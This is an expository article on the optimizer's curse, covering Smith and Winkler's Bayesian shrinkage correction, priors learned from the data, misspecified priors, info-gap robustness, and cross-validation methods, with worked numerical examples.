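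How an organisation reacts to such disappointment depends on what it thinks caused it. Rasmusen cites a survey of financial officers at large American companies by Pruitt and Gitman, in which 80% thought that revenue forecasts for proposed projects were too high. Of these, 37% considered the overstatement intentional and 36% put it down to inexperience. Both explanations blame the forecasters, although selection alone could have produced some of the shortfall. Rasmusen argues that managers could still arrive at a sensible policy from a mistaken diagnosis. A boss who thinks staff become attached to their projects, or who raises the threshold until adopted projects stop performing worse than what they replaced, may end up about as cautious as the theory recommends, but staff who produced honest estimates would get the blame.

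Smith and Winkler were therefore not the first to notice the effect or to see that it calls for a correction. Winkler had written about bidding with Brooks in 1980, and *The Optimizer's Curse* cites that paper as well as papers by Capen and his colleagues, Brown, and Harrison and March. It does not cite Brown's 1978 paper, Smidt, Miller or Rasmusen, whose model already contained a Bayesian correction for normally distributed values and errors.

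Rasmusen assumed symmetric distributions and errors that are independent of one another and of the true values, and showed that every estimate above the average value of new policies is too high in expectation. Smith and Winkler's theorem is more general because it doesn't need those assumptions, but its conclusion is weaker because it concerns the average over many choices, not each particular estimate. They also brought the problem to decision analysts and noted in their abstract that other optimisation-based methods work in a similar way.

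The name they gave the effect probably helped too. Gelman had worked on the same problem independently with Rogard and Lu, and their 2007 paper also used Bayesian methods to correct the bias, though for decision trees. He thinks Smith and Winkler made a much better case for the problem's importance. His own paper has been cited three times in nearly twenty years, which he partly blames on its title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees".

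## Does the Bayesian correction remove the curse?

It does if the decision maker's prior is right. Smith and Winkler recommend treating the results of a study as noisy evidence and combining them with what the decision maker believed beforehand. The procedure has four steps:

1. Assign a prior distribution to the true values μ, describing how good alternatives of this kind tend to be and how much they vary.
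2. Describe the accuracy of the study with a distribution for the estimates V given μ.
3. After the study, use Bayes' rule to calculate each alternative's posterior mean, v̂_i = E[μ_i | V].
4. Choose the alternative with the highest posterior mean, and expect that value from it.

Smith and Winkler call the Bayesian correction "disciplined skepticism". The executive in their opening story feels uneasy about a recommendation but doesn't know how much to discount it, and the posterior mean determines the size of that discount.

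### Why the expected surprise is zero

Let k be the alternative with the highest posterior mean. Once the study is complete, the estimates V determine both k and v̂_k, so

E[μ_k − v̂_k | V] = E[μ_k | V] − v̂_k = v̂_k − v̂_k = 0.

This holds for every set of estimates and therefore on average over all of them. The choice is fixed here because the estimates are fixed, whereas in the original theorem the true values were fixed and the choice varied with the errors.

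The rule also leads to better choices on average, a point that *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves because Smith and Winkler did not address it explicitly. If i* is the alternative with the highest raw estimate, then

E[μ_k] − E[μ_i*] = E[v̂_k − v̂_i*] ≥ 0,

because no alternative has a higher posterior mean than k. Tran (2017), in *Bayesian-adjusted Estimates in Project Selection*, reports that Vilkkumaa and colleagues reached the same conclusion for whole portfolios of projects.

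### Shrinkage

Suppose the true values are independent and normally distributed around a prior mean m with standard deviation τ, and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The posterior mean is then

v̂_i = αV_i + (1 − α)m, where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight α is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between alternatives. It is 1 for a perfect study, so the decision maker uses the estimate unchanged, and close to 0 for a worthless one, so the decision maker relies almost entirely on the prior mean. Rasmusen's rule of going halfway between the average policy and the estimate is the case α = 1/2.

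Shrinkage can reverse a ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. In this example m is 0 and τ is 10.

| Alternative | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | α | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

The executive should choose B, although A has the higher estimate. If both studies were equally accurate, the same increasing formula would apply to both estimates, and their order would stay the same. With a common prior and equal precision, the correction therefore changes the value the executive should expect but not which option to choose.

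The formula also gives the expected disappointment of someone who ignores it. With three such alternatives, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), so the highest averages 0.85√(σ² + τ²) above m. The true value of that alternative averages only α times as far above m. The difference is

0.85σ²/√(σ² + τ²).

If σ and τ are both 10, the highest estimate averages 12 above the prior mean, but the true value of that alternative averages only 6 above it, so the average disappointment is 6. A study that halves the errors reduces the disappointment to 1.9, a fall of more than two-thirds. When all the true values were equal, halving the errors only halved the disappointment. Here the true values differ, so the better study also makes it easier to tell good alternatives from bad ones.

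Tran reports that Smith and Winkler found that positive correlation among the true values increases the disappointment, but that raising this correlation along with the correlation among the estimates reduces it. A small change to the formula explains both results. If the true values have a correlation of ρ, only the fraction 1 − ρ of their variance distinguishes one alternative from another, so (1 − ρ)τ² replaces τ². With ρ = 0.5, the disappointment rises from 6 to 6.9. If the errors have the same correlation, (1 − ρ)σ² also replaces σ², and the disappointment falls to 4.2.

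### Does the highest posterior mean need a second correction?

Choosing the highest of the adjusted estimates does not bring the curse back, though a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that it should, because the adjusted values are still estimates. As the proof shows, a posterior mean is already the average true value given everything the study found, including that this alternative ranked highest. Subtracting more to account for the selection would make the figure too low.

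Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian draws the same conclusion about a treatment whether it was the planned subject of the analysis or drew attention because of its high score. Many statisticians find this hard to accept. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated the point with 1,000 simulated experiments, each with ten drugs. The true effects had a standard deviation of 1 and the errors a standard deviation of 2, so α was 0.2. Senn picked a drug at random in half of the experiments and the drug with the highest estimate in the other half. The true effect rose by 0.19 per unit of estimated effect in the random group and by 0.20 in the selected group, a difference due to chance. A drug with an estimated effect of 3 therefore has a true effect of about 0.6 on average, whether it was picked at random or for its high estimate.

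Longer lists lead to more disappointment, and the formula corrects for this even though α doesn't depend on the number of alternatives. A longer list tends to produce a higher top estimate, and the formula subtracts a fixed share of that estimate's distance from the prior mean. With σ and τ both 10, it subtracts an average of 6 from the highest of three estimates and 10.9 from the highest of ten.

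The argument requires V to include every estimate that influenced the choice. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, by researchers at Meta, contrasts two cases. If a company tests many different product changes and launches those that pass a threshold, the ordinary posterior needs no adjustment. If it tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the tests that pass, the posterior from those tests will be too optimistic. An executive who sees only the favourable studies of a project has the same problem as in the second case.

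### Learning the prior from the estimates

The simple formula assumes that the decision maker knows m. Smith and Winkler also propose a hierarchical model, in which the prior mean is itself uncertain and the estimates help to reveal it. Each estimate then shrinks towards a mixture of the original prior mean and the average of all the estimates. Suppose the decision maker's initial guess for m is m₀, with a standard deviation of ω. In the normal case with equal errors, m₀ gives way to

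m̂ = wV̄ + (1 − w)m₀, where w = nω²/(nω² + τ² + σ²),

and V̄ is the average of the n estimates. The rest of the calculation is as before, with m̂ in place of m.

For example, three projects might have estimates of 12, 18 and 30, with an initial guess of 0 for m and standard deviations ω, τ and σ all equal to 10. The estimates average 20 and the weight w on that average is 0.6, so m̂ is 12. The posterior means are then 12, 15 and 21. If the decision maker had been certain that m was 0, the posterior means would have been 6, 9 and 15. They are higher when m is uncertain because the other projects' high estimates are evidence that the whole group is better than expected.

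Senn shows that the posterior mean of the top alternative can depend heavily on how such a prior divides the total variance of the true values between differences within the group and differences between groups. In his example, this total variance is 1 and the errors have a variance of 0.5. The highest estimate is 3 and the others average 1. The table gives the posterior mean of the top alternative for different divisions of the total variance.

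| Share of variance within the group | 1 alternative | 2 alternatives | 5 alternatives | 100 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.19 |

If the alternatives in a group are all equally good, the other 99 estimates show that the high one was mostly luck. If the alternatives differ a lot, those 99 estimates slightly raise its posterior mean. The decision maker cannot learn from a single group how much groups differ from one another and has to get that part of the prior from elsewhere, which Senn finds "a little disturbing".

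The estimates can also be used to infer how much the alternatives differ. Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* invented ten labelled boxes of gold coins. The first box had a reliable label of 50. The other nine labels were off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they ranged from 36 to 60, with an average of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so α is about 0.07. The box labelled 60 should therefore hold about 49 coins, slightly fewer than the first box. This calculation is rough because it uses only nine labels, but it leads to the right choice, since the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine boxes.

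Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2005) took a similar approach in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, the manuscript of their 2007 article. They imagined two methods of teaching mathematics, each better in some school districts than in others, and wanted to predict national test scores if every district used its better method. One of their corrections for the optimizer's curse was a hierarchical model that estimated the prior from all the districts together. The other was a bootstrap, which treats the estimates as the true values, calculates how large the bias would then be and subtracts it. In simulations with 20 districts and three observations of each method per district, the two corrections removed similar amounts of bias.

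In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman describes the papers by Rogard and colleagues and by Smith and Winkler as two cases of one general principle, but they estimate different quantities. Rogard and colleagues estimate the average true value of the better method, E[max μ | V], which suits a planner who will learn which method is better before using it. Smith and Winkler's executive must choose before learning this and can expect only the highest posterior mean, max E[μ | V]. If two methods have equal posterior means and independent normal uncertainty, the first figure is higher by 0.56 posterior standard deviations. An executive who used it would still be disappointed.

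### What happens if the prior is wrong

The proof of zero surprise assumes that the true values follow the decision maker's prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* arrives at this condition through a puzzle. Under a very flat prior, which treats a huge range of true values as almost equally likely, posterior means are nearly the same as raw estimates, yet only the posterior means are supposed to be free of the curse. If the true values were that spread out, the highest estimate would nearly always belong to the best alternative, and there would be hardly any disappointment to remove. If they are much closer together, the flat prior removes almost none of the disappointment.

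The table shows the expected disappointment with three alternatives when σ and τ are both 10 but the decision maker uses a different value for τ.

| Standard deviation of the prior used | α | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | −3.6 |
| 10 (correct) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 5.9 |
| No correction | 1 | 6.0 |

A prior that is too narrow produces pleasant surprises, but it can also lead a firm to reject good projects. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* predicts that people will more often make the opposite error, because when they are unsure they tend to choose a prior that is too wide, which removes only part of the curse.

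An error in the prior mean can also change the choice. In the earlier example, the posterior means of A and B are 6 + 0.5m and 7.2 + 0.2m, where m is the prior mean. B is better if m is below 4, and A is better if m is above 4. A decision maker who isn't sure whether projects of this kind are worth 3 or 5 on average has no firm reason to overrule the raw ranking.

Normal priors also do badly when a few alternatives are exceptionally good. The formula removes the same share of every estimate's distance from the mean, so it takes the most from the rare large success. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* deals with this by allowing a wider prior for experiments with larger estimated effects. With a prior mean of zero, its method reduces an estimate V by

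4σ²V/(V² + τ² + 4σ²).

If σ and τ are both 1, this correction subtracts 0.89 from an estimate of 2, close to the 1 that ordinary shrinkage subtracts. From an estimate of 10, it subtracts only 0.38, while ordinary shrinkage subtracts 5. In the Meta team's simulations, ordinary shrinkage was best when the prior was correct, but with extremely heavy-tailed effects it did worse than no correction.

The team then tested both methods on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new users. Compared with the raw estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute difference from the repeat result by 12%, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21%. Since the repeat results also contain errors, these percentages probably understate the improvement in accuracy. They are good evidence that shrinkage works for a company with a long record of similar experiments from which to estimate the prior, but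 few executives considering an unusual investment have such a record.

Even with a correct prior, the correction has a drawback for anyone who cares about more than the average. Tran simulated companies that fund every project above a threshold. When fewer than half of the proposals were truly good, companies that used unadjusted estimates funded more projects than those that shrank their estimates, including more of the biggest successes and more failures. Their projects were worth less on average, but a venture fund that depends on finding one or two outstanding companies might prefer that result.

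### Is there a usable prior?

Effective altruists, who try to work out where money does the most good, have argued about this at length. They often compare a charity with modest, well-measured benefits to a speculative project with enormous estimated benefits. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* applies Smith and Winkler's remedy to such comparisons and calls it "rather straightforward", but one reader replied that it wasn't obvious which prior to use. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* had grown more sceptical that anyone could implement the adjustment in practice, and considered offering a large bounty for a workable solution.

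Suppose the well-measured charity has an estimated value of 20 with an error of 1, the speculative one has an estimated value of 200 with an error of 100, and the prior mean is 0. If τ is 10, the posterior means are about 20 and 2. If τ is 100, they are about 20 and 100. The Bayesian formula is correct in both cases, but the choice depends on how much charities of this kind vary, which the two sides are likely to disagree about. Defenders of the method reply that disagreement about inputs doesn't refute it, and that donors can check whether a ranking survives a range of reasonable priors. Critics prefer projects that look promising under several different models. In this example, checking a range of priors would at least show the donor that the next thing to investigate is how much these charities vary.

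Ben-Haim has the same worry about Smith and Winkler's probability distributions, asking "where do you get these pdf's?" His alternative, info-gap analysis, doesn't use any. The decision maker names the lowest acceptable value, q, and a rough scale of error for each alternative, s_i. The robustness of an alternative is the number of multiples of s_i by which its estimate could be too high before its true value fell below q:

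(V_i − q)/s_i.

The decision maker picks the most robust alternative. For A and B above, with s equal to 10 and 5, a decision maker who only needs to break even finds a robustness of 1.2 for A and 1.8 for B, and chooses B. One who needs at least 8 finds 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, and chooses A. The choice switches from B to A at q = 6.

Ranking by robustness penalises noisy estimates without using a prior, but it doesn't correct their optimism. If s_i is the standard deviation of a normal error, this ranking is the same as ranking by the probability of reaching q under a flat prior. For A, the probability of breaking even is 88% under the flat prior and 80% under the prior used in the example. Info-gap analysis also gives no expected value, so an executive who has to set a budget would still need to get one elsewhere.

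### Fresh estimates

A second study can remove the bias without any prior. Suppose each alternative has two unbiased estimates, V_i^A and V_i^B, with independent errors. The decision maker chooses the alternative with the highest first estimate and uses its second estimate as the expected value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that the expected surprise is then zero, as with the repeated website tests. Data scientists do the same when they select a predictive model with one part of their data and measure its accuracy on another. The two estimates must not share a bias, which was the difficulty with splitting the data in the refugee simulation.

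Splitting a fixed budget between two studies makes both noisier. With three alternatives and σ and τ both 10, choosing on the full study gains an average of 6 over the prior mean. Choosing on half the data raises the standard deviation of the errors to 14.1 and reduces the gain to 4.9. The value predicted from the other half is right on average, but its error also has a standard deviation of 14.1, compared with 7.1 for the posterior mean from the full study. A correct prior is therefore valuable. Without one, it may be cheaper to run the full study first and then pay for a second study of only the apparent winner.

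Other methods correct a single set of estimates without a prior. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, derive estimates that are as likely to be too high as too low given which alternative won, along with confidence intervals that account for the selection. *Valuing Winners* compared several such methods in simulated experiments and found that none was best in every case. When the treatments were equally good or nearly so, cross-fitting was the least biased. It selects on one part of the data, estimates on the other, then swaps the parts and averages the results. When the differences were large, the raw estimate did best because there was little bias to correct.

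The raw estimates did best for choosing a treatment, as opposed to predicting its effect, whenever the treatments differed. Corrections also tend to make an estimate more variable, so a company may no longer be able to tell with confidence whether a new version beats its current one.
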